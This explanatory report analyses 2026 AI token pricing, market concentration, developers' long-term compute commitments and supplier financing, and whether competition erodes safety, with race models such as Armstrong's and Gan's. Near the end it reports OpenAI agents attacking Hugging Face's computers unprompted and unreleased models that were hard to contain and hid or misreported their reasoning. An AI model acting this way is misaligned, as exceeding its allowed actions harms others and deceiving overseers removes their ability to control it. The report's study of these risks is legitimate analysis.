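The elasticity is the logarithm of the factor by which tokens rose divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the price fell. Luna's price fell to a tenth and its tokens rose 13.8-fold, so its elasticity is log 13.8 ÷ log 10, or 1.14. The discounts were only 50% for the first three days, so the true elasticities are slightly higher than in the table. But Sol's use also grew, so use of the other two might have risen a little even without the discounts.

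Luna's figure is close to the 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues found, but unlike theirs, it includes customers who came to Luna from other developers' models. Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and OpenRouter estimated that about three-quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI. The rest came from OpenAI's other models, so the company's total income from the platform rose less than the table suggests.

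The Luna result also shows the risk of a very deep price cut. Customers spent about 40% more but used nearly fourteen times as many tokens. If serving a token had cost even a tenth of Luna's original price, the discounted sales would only have covered the cost of serving them.

About 32% of the customers who used Luna or Terra during the offer used one of them again in the following six days. Total daily use was higher than during the offer, which means some large customers stayed. But OpenAI's own price cuts were still in effect, and Luna cost 80% less than at launch, so these customers' behavior does not show whether they would have paid the original price.

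Over a longer period, from early January to late November 2026, OpenRouter customers' use of paid tokens grew 52-fold and their spending grew 8.4-fold, while the average price per token fell 84%. Attributing all of that growth to lower prices would imply a price elasticity of demand above two, which is too high because better models, the spread of agents and new customers also increased usage.

OpenRouter's own elasticity measure was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). In the last four weeks of that period, customers used 39% more tokens than in the previous four but spent about the same amount, so lower prices were no longer noticeably increasing spending on the platform.

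Spending held up better elsewhere. At Vercel, another company that gives customers access to many models, the cost per token fell to 43% of its April level by October, but total spending rose. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that token use among Ramp's customers grew 11.1-fold and spending grew 4.7-fold. Dubach (2026), however, argues in *Jevons Paradox in AI* that prices are falling about as fast as volume is growing, so cheaper tokens alone will not increase revenue. The evidence from late 2026 supports Dubach's argument on OpenRouter but does not settle the question for the whole market.

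### The rise of open-weight models

Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% to 45% in the first half of 2025, then fell back to about 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to popular proprietary models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1, which was fast and cheap. Proprietary developers can evidently win back price-conscious customers with a model that is cheap enough.

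By OpenRouter's own count, the share then rose further, from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later. OpenRouter gives two main reasons. Open-weight models became good enough to run agents, which only a few laboratories' models could do well at the start of the year. Agents also grew from 19% to 79% of the platform's tokens, and at that volume small differences in price add up quickly. The average price per million tokens fell from $1.00 in early January to 12 cents in November for users of agents, and from 82 cents to 41 cents for people using models directly.

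Proprietary models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter but about a quarter of the tokens, so their average price per token was roughly eight to ten times that of open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found about the same gap in 2025 between models of equal ability, but the 2026 OpenRouter comparison does not adjust for differences in ability.

Use of proprietary models on OpenRouter grew about fifteenfold between the first week of December 2025 and the last full week of November 2026, even though their share of tokens fell from 69% to 22%. The total number of tokens OpenRouter handled per week rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion. Many of the tokens that went to open-weight models probably came from work that customers would not have paid proprietary prices for.

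The 78% figure almost certainly overstates how widely open-weight models are used. Woolf describes OpenRouter as the place people now go for these models, while a company that wants only Claude or GPT can buy access directly or through its cloud provider.

### How concentrated is the market?

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. A market with four companies holding 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% has an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. American agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

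Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a concentration index of about 1,150 for the use of leading models, equivalent to a market of nearly nine equal-sized companies. Cloud computing scored 1,410. By this measure, customers have a reasonable choice of providers in both markets.

The answer depends on how one defines the market. Demirer and colleagues calculated the index separately for each kind of work on OpenRouter in 2025. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored nearly 8,000. A company that needs a programming assistant can't substitute a model that is good only at writing poetry, so a customer may have far fewer choices than the overall index suggests. An index based on spending instead of usage might also look different, since proprietary models receive most of the spending.

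Even an accurate index of market concentration does not measure a company's power to raise prices. A developer may lead because its model is better, but can lose that lead within months if customers are willing to switch. Prices dropped sharply in 2026 even though OpenAI and Anthropic were by far the largest independent sellers of proprietary models.

Akimitsu found much higher concentration among the suppliers of chip components and equipment. Three companies make essentially all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, giving that market a concentration index of 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, scores 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, the maximum, because a single company makes them. Competition among developers can push down the price of using a model, but it does little to lower what developers pay for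 these parts.

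## Long-term computing commitments and the risk of weak demand

Developers can cut their prices quickly, but multi-year contracts fix much of their computing costs. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing and the buildings and power it requires, with payments stretching to 2045, while most of its customers had made no comparable commitment to keep buying.

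### Why developers commit so early

Anthropic typically arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before the capacity is usable, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). New sites can take longer. In August 2026 OpenAI reserved up to about eight gigawatts at a complex in Pike County, Ohio, but the first 800 megawatts will come into use by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

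A developer that waits to secure computing capacity may find it already sold, or may have to pay much more for it, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. Anthropic competes for computing with some of the world's richest companies, including its own suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

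The economics of a single purchase also favour buying early. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 40 cents and earns $1 if a customer uses it. The developer loses 40 cents if the unit sits idle, but misses out on 60 cents of profit if a customer wants a unit it doesn't have. Adding a unit is therefore profitable, on average, whenever the chance of using it is above 40%. A developer that followed this rule would often end up with idle chips, and a bad enough year could bankrupt it.

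Dario Amodei described a more cautious rule in December 2025. He said Anthropic planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat about nine times in ten, so that it could still pay its bills if demand was weak. This protection depends on how accurate the forecasts are. Anthropic's forecasts for early 2026 were far too low, and a similar overestimate would leave it with capacity it could not sell.

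### Different kinds of promise

A take-or-pay commitment requires the buyer to pay for computing capacity even if the buyer doesn't use it. News reports often combine these commitments with much looser ones in a single total.

| Kind of promise | What the buyer owes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay commitment | A minimum sum, whatever it uses | Anthropic's contract with Google Cloud, at least $121.3 billion |
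| Cancellable contract | Payments until the notice period ends | Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion |
| Estimated purchase | A sum that depends on price and delivery | Anthropic's order for Google-designed chips from 2028 |
| Option | Nothing, unless it decides to buy | A right to rent more space in a data centre later |
| Announced intention | Usually nothing | A spending target shown to investors |

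Anthropic has take-or-pay contracts with all three of its large cloud suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimums of $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of services from Google by July 2033, it would normally still have to pay the other $21.3 billion. It can leave these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach, although it can cancel parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft has not delivered.

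The SpaceX deals, which have grown since the original lease, are much easier to leave. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), spending should reach about $3.1 billion a month, but the deals can be ended with 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic may therefore pay far less than $120.5 billion.

### How much Anthropic has promised

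Totals for Anthropic ranged from $475 billion to $900 billion within about two weeks, mostly because people counted different things.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | First public prospectus, 26 October | Purchases of cloud computing |
| Up to $750 billion | The same prospectus | Those purchases plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | The same prospectus | Parekh's count by partner |
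| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same total, updated |

Kahn reported the $475 billion and $750 billion totals. Anthropic's first prospectus left the overall total blank and gave several overlapping measures, as Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains. One of them was $321.4 billion of leases signed but not yet started. Adding all of these leases to $475 billion gives $796 billion, close to Parekh's figure, whereas $750 billion leaves room for only $275 billion of leases. The gap may therefore come from how the leases were counted. Anthropic's own total has replaced both figures.

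Anthropic may spend less or more than the $900.9 billion total. In the 2 November version, $213.8 billion came from agreements that Anthropic or a supplier could still end, or that depended on conditions such as the supplier securing financing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic also left out $150 billion to $175 billion of purchases whose cost it could only estimate.

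Some of the longest commitments are for electricity. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom for five years, but some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years and require it to pay fuel costs without a cap. A builder can borrow against a contract of that length to build a gas-fired power station. Anthropic will still be paying for the electricity after several generations of chips have worn out or become obsolete.

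Anthropic keeps some flexibility by leasing buildings first and choosing most of the chips later. If demand weakens before a building is ready, it can delay buying the chips, which are the more expensive part, but it will still owe rent.

### How little revenue is under contract

Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026, equal to about eight weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate. This total combines money customers have already paid for future service with amounts they cannot cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Many other customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

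The comparison makes Anthropic's position look weaker than it is, because customers without long contracts may still keep buying. Rijo reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. But that rate was measured during a boom, and Anthropic would still have to pay for its computing contracts if the boom ended.

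### Could Anthropic pay if demand weakened?

Anthropic has published part of its payment schedule for computing. It owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with almost all the rest due between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table shows roughly how much revenue Anthropic would need to keep these payments at the same share of revenue as its computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 (58 cents per dollar) or the second (48 cents).

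| Period | Payments per year | Revenue needed at 58 cents | Revenue needed at 48 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $122 billion | $147 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion on average | $202 billion | $244 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion on average | $52 billion | $62 billion |

Third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion annualized, and Parekh put the run rate at the end of October at about $81 billion. To keep to the third-quarter ratio, Anthropic would have to sell at about one and a half times the end-of-October rate over the next year, and at two and a half times that rate in the period to 2030. Neither target looks extreme, since revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, although Anthropic expects growth to slow. The low payments after 2030 are misleading, because Anthropic will have to replace its expiring chip leases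 if it is still competing then.

Anthropic could probably survive several years without growth. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November share sales brought in another $117.6 billion. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year until the end of 2030, the scheduled payments would exceed revenue by a total of about $107 billion. Other costs, at the third-quarter pace and without the non-cash donation charge, would add about $96 billion. Anthropic would have roughly $46 billion left.

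If revenue instead fell by a third and stayed there, Anthropic would run out of money in early 2030 by the same calculation. It could delay that by cancelling contracts or cutting staff and research, and the fees it pays to cloud marketplaces would fall along with its sales. Signing more contracts in the meantime would make it run out sooner. On these assumptions, a pause in growth is less dangerous than a lasting loss of customers.

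### OpenAI's larger plan

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its position is harder to assess. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion in OpenAI's signed computing contracts, including $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. This outside tally includes some maximum amounts, and most of the contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so it is unclear how much OpenAI could avoid paying.

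OpenAI's spending plans have also grown. In February 2026 it told investors it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) described a reported increase to $750 billion in July. A company presentation from the same month, obtained by the Financial Times, put the total for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) cautions that the $856 billion covers infrastructure as well as computing, so some of the increase may come from a broader definition of spending.

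The same presentation projected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 77% a year. If revenue grew steadily at that rate, it would total about $760 billion over the five years. Even if OpenAI met this forecast, it would spend $1.13 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue over that period.

OpenAI expected to use $278 billion of cash by the end of 2030, less than the $305 billion it had projected in May. Stan explains that cash use can fall while spending rises because partners finance much of the construction. OpenAI therefore depends on its partners' willingness to keep paying as well as on its own sales. Its annual run rate of about $50 billion barely moved in the autumn, although its plan needs sales to grow almost tenfold.

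### When suppliers finance their customers

A supplier can help a customer buy its products by lending it money, buying its shares or accepting payment later. Cloud companies did this in their first partnerships with developers, which led to circular spending. Chip makers now do it on a larger scale.

In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. It invested $30 billion instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). That money was part of a $110 billion round that also included Amazon, described in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). In August, however, Nvidia agreed to back the first phase of OpenAI's Ohio project with up to $105 billion. If it provides the full amount, its support for OpenAI will exceed the original $100 billion.

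Broadcom finances Anthropic more directly, by leasing it chips and agreeing to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can never draw this money as cash. The 9% annual interest is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to $1.56 billion.

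According to the prospectus, the further financing promised in the spring is up to $20 billion from Google and up to $15 billion from Amazon, less than the sums reported in April. Both commitments depend on milestones. Amazon's are targets for computing capacity, while some of Google's are targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can postpone payment if Anthropic misses the revenue targets, so some of Google's financing could be unavailable in a downturn, when Anthropic would need it.

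The seven buyers in the $26 billion private sale alongside Anthropic's public offering were all suppliers to the company. They were Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, plus AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which sell chips or parts, directly or through others. The sale was conditional on the public offering going ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026). The $26 billion would cover less than five months of the payments due in the following year, and public investors paid the same price. The deal is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic needed its suppliers' money, but it gives those suppliers a direct interest in the company's success.

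### Who would bear the losses

Supplier financing spreads the losses from weak demand beyond the developer. Suppose a leasing company borrows $9 billion to help buy $10 billion of chips and rents them to a developer. The chip maker promises to cover the lenders' losses if the chips lose too much value. If the developer stops paying and the chips sell for only $5 billion, the leasing company loses the $1 billion it invested and the chip maker owes the lenders $4 billion. The chip maker had reported a $10 billion sale while keeping much of the risk.

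In a similar financing deal reported in June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom was to support the chips' resale value for the safest classes of debt, according to Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*, which found no public confirmation that the deal had closed.

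A shared loss is easier for each company to absorb, provided that its other business stays strong. If OpenAI loses customers to Anthropic, for example, Nvidia can lose money on its investment in OpenAI but gain on its investment in Anthropic. A general fall in demand for AI would lower the value of Nvidia's shares in both developers, its new orders and the resale value of its chips all at once. The owners of data centres and power stations would also lose money, as would their lenders, because the owners' loans rely on the developers' promises to pay.

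Take-or-pay contracts entitle suppliers to payment from a struggling developer, but they don't ensure that it can pay. Anthropic is a large customer of Google and Amazon, and both own shares in it, so either might prefer to renegotiate rather than bankrupt it, though neither is contractually required to.

### Are developers building too much?

Anthropic argues that demand will exceed supply. In a draft prospectus described in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), it predicted that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". The shortages of 2026, which led to usage limits and high prices for computing power bought at short notice, support this view. If demand is weak, a developer can still use some of its unsold chips to train its next model.

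A computing shortage in 2026 is weaker evidence of demand in 2029, when much of the new capacity will be running, than of demand in 2026. Buyers who fear a shortage may also reserve more than they need, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Anthropic's growth has slowed, OpenAI's sales have stalled, and developers are finding ways to do the same work with less computing. By late 2026, lower prices on OpenRouter were increasing use but hardly increasing customers' spending, which developers need to pay their suppliers.

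The two sides are often arguing about different things, since the world may eventually use all the computing that developers have ordered even if some of those developers cannot pay for it in time. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers then needed, and many went bankrupt. Internet traffic later filled much of the cable, which benefited companies that had bought it cheaply. AI chips lose their value much faster than cable, so a few years of weak demand would do more lasting damage to their owners.

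For now, the evidence of overbuilding is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI's plan would cost more than its own forecast revenue, and its growth has already fallen short. Anthropic has a large cash reserve and could meet its current schedule for several years without any growth. But its minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, so Amodei gave his assurance about cautious planning before Anthropic made most of these commitments.

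Anthropic does not owe Microsoft for capacity that Microsoft fails to provide, so late delivery would reduce Anthropic's bills. But it would also leave Anthropic short of chips if demand stayed strong.

### How fixed payments change a developer's choices

Anthropic told investors that, to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Fixed payments add to the usual pressure to grow because they are due even if revenue doesn't increase.

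When demand is weak, long-term computing commitments affect prices first. A developer that has already paid for idle chips spends almost nothing extra to serve another customer, so it gains from a sale even at a very low price. If several developers have idle chips, each has a reason to undercut the others. These price cuts may hardly raise their total revenue, while their payments for computing stay the same.

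Fixed payments also raise the cost of delaying a new model. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models and owes an average of $5.9 billion a month under its contracts over the coming year. If it holds back a model and customers leave for a competitor, it still owes those payments. Slow sales could also delay money that Anthropic is counting on, because Google's financing agreement includes revenue targets.

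Shareholders expect growth too. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offering price, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The founders' voting control partly protects them from impatient investors, but a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money for more computing capacity.

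Anthropic is trying to pass some of the risk to its customers. It offers businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments they cannot cancel. These contracts make it harder to switch to a better or cheaper model, so customers may want a large discount.

Anthropic was probably under little pressure to fill idle chips in 2026, because it had more customers than it could serve. That could change from 2027 if the new data centres add capacity faster than sales grow.

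## Whether competition leads developers to take less care over safety

Many people in AI, including the heads of several leading developers, believe that competition pushes companies to train and release models before they know how to make them safe. The usual argument has four premises:

1. A developer that gets ahead earns much more than one that falls behind.
2. Safety work uses time or computing, or makes a model less capable, so it slows a developer down.
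3. Customers and investors do not pay enough for safety to make up for this.
4. No developer can make its competitors slow down too.

If all four are true, each developer takes less care than it would if its competitors had to be equally careful, and they all reach an outcome none of them wanted. Long-term computing contracts add to the pressure because payments are due whether or not a new model is ready.

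### How well the premises hold up

Getting ahead clearly brings in more revenue, at least for a while. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, and its growth slowed when OpenAI's Astra impressed users. But a developer that falls behind can recover, as Google did after ChatGPT's release. The premise that getting ahead matters is strongest for people who expect AI to speed up AI research, because a lead of a few months might then keep growing.

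Safety testing delays the release of finished models, and safety researchers use chips that could train the next model or serve customers. But some safety work also improves the product. Safety researchers helped develop training on human ratings, for example. Commercial and safety goals conflict more over preventing rare disasters, because few customers would notice if a developer skipped testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

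Customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their files, but they have less reason to pay for protecting strangers. They also can't see how a developer trained its model or what it tested. Investors may care somewhat more about harm to strangers. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an accident that damaged the whole industry would hurt both investments. But these three companies also earn more when developers buy more computing power.

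A developer cannot give orders to its competitors, but it can influence them by setting an example they want to copy or by asking governments to make rules that bind all developers.

### A worked example with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have a new model and can either release it now or test it for three months first. If they release at the same time, each earns $5 billion. If only one releases now, it earns $7 billion and the other earns $3 billion. Each untested release has a 15% chance of causing an accident that costs each company $10 billion, perhaps because governments restrict their sales. An untested release therefore costs each company $1.5 billion on average, whichever of them made it.

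The table shows A's expected profit in billions of dollars, first in this basic case and then with one change to the rules.

| What the developers do | Basic case | Customers spend $2 billion more if both test | $1 billion fine for an untested release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Only A releases now | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Only B releases now | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both release now | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

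In the basic case, A does better by releasing now whatever B does ($5.5 billion against $5.0 billion if B tests, and $2.0 billion against $1.5 billion if B doesn't). The same is true for B, so both release and each ends up with $2 billion, when each could have had $5 billion if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Releasing now brings A $2 billion in extra sales, while A bears only half of the $3 billion that the risk costs the two companies. A would gain from testing alone only if the chance of an accident were above 20%, but both companies would gain from testing together even if waiting cost each of them nearly $3 billion in lost sales.

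If customers spend more when companies A and B both test, A should test as long as it expects B to do so. An agreement to test could then hold without penalties, provided each company can check whether the other is testing. With a $1 billion fine for not testing, each company does better by testing, whatever the other does.

The result depends on how much a developer gains by going first. In the example, A would test even without an agreement if going first brought in less than $1.5 billion of extra sales. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the gain from going first and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

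### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early mathematical version of the race argument nine years before ChatGPT. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

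In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, differences in ability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A small cut in safety, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

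*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*)

If this value exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity between them makes the result less safe. The table applies the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived for three cases, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
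| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In a model of the AI race, information about capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak can make up for it by taking risks. When every team knows where the others stand, the strongest team takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. Its safety level is its lead over the next team divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams, so the danger is greatest when the race is close. With five teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, halving *e* reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

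When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks. Adding teams can then make the race safer if capability matters enough, because a weak team becomes less likely to win.

Today's developers are probably closest to the case in which everyone's capability is known, since test scores show roughly how released models compare. But companies also hold stronger models that outsiders cannot test. The result about information applies to information about capability, so it is not a reason to withhold safety practices from competitors.

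The model simplifies the AI market by assuming a single race with one winner, no customers who might prefer a safer product, and precautions that always slow a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. A real developer can lose one round and sell a better AI model six months later, and it might suffer far more than its competitors from an accident it caused.

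### What later models add

Some later models include the chance that a careless developer gets caught. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers divide the market in proportion to their speed, but one that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. If skipping precautions doubled a developer's speed, its share against a careful competitor would rise from a half to two-thirds. But if the chance of discovery were above 25%, its expected share would be lower than the half it would get by being careful. Outside testing could therefore change developers' behavior even without a fine, if customers heard about the results and cared about them.

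*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if a catastrophe would hurt a company just as much whoever caused it, the risk of one need not make the company slow down, however severe it would be. This holds only if the company's competitor would go ahead just as dangerously. A developer that can reduce the overall risk by holding back still has some reason to do so.

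Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much competition adds to the risk of catastrophe. The paper models three developers during the period between the arrival of AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe would destroy what every developer hopes to earn.

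A developer in this race accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for income, *κ* measures how much arriving early improves the chance of winning the market, and *π* is the winner's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the formula gives 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the same pace for all developers, each month of delay would need to reduce the hazard by only 0.25%.

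| Situation in Gan's model | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One nearly stops, the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All must spend 25% on safety research instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| A common rule sets everyone's pace | 0.06% | 6% |

In the model, a single developer that almost stops achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. Compulsory safety research lowers the risk, but developers offset some of the benefit by going faster. As in the older model, more competitors increase the risk, from a 53% chance of catastrophe with two developers to 81% with four. Publishing every finding immediately would slow the race as much as the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. Gan notes that in practice publication is late and incomplete, and that it also helps foreign competitors.

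These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that developers would spend half their computing on capability research and set *κ* to produce this result, so the paper cannot show that the incentive to race is that strong. With a 25% risk instead, competition for the market explained 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. The model also ignores income from customers during the race, so it provides little evidence about whether buyers reward caution.

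### Testing and safety policies since 2023

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

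In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for tests that had once taken months. Some had less than a week to examine its o3 model. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient through automation and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

A few days later OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

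Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed for weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to create the same danger without equivalent protection, and OpenAI later wrote a similar exception. Google wrote in February 2025 that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise, in place since 2023, to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised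 regular public reports on risk.

Anthropic's new condition resembles the result in *Racing to the precipice* that a team with a larger lead can take more care over safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe choices to being behind, although an idealised race differs greatly from the situation of a company with customers and staff.

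In the summer of 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, without being asked to. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training after this and similar incidents. Later that month, an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

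*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies doubted that anyone could safely release their strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They described models that were hard to contain in tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

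OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

### Did competition cause these changes?

Shorter testing does not by itself show that developers are taking less care. They now release models more often, so each one may differ less from the last, and computers can run in hours some tests that once took people weeks. But some problems take time to find, however fast the computers are. An outsider would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped, and what problems those tests might have revealed, to judge whether OpenAI was being efficient or hasty.

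The exception in OpenAI's framework shows that the company expected competitors' behavior to matter to its safety decisions, but not that it has lowered any safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any reduction, so outsiders should be able to tell if it uses the exception.

Kaplan's explanation is more direct, since a senior executive named competition as a reason for withdrawing a promise. Even so, a company that wants more freedom anyway can use competitors as an excuse. Anthropic also gave other reasons, including the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities and a political climate hostile to regulation. OpenAI had likewise cited both competition and safety when it kept GPT-4's details secret. Several motives can lead to the same policy, and readers cannot tell from its text which one was decisive.

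The fears Mills reported are good evidence of what some well-informed employees believe about their employers, but they are not evidence that executives have already released a model they knew to be unsafe.

A monopoly might also rush, because it too loses income while it waits. To show that competition matters, we would need to compare how a company behaves with and without a serious competitor. The closest example is Google, which released a chatbot only after ChatGPT threatened its search business. But Google had mainly been worried about wrong answers and its reputation, so the case does not show that a company would take the same chances with a catastrophe.

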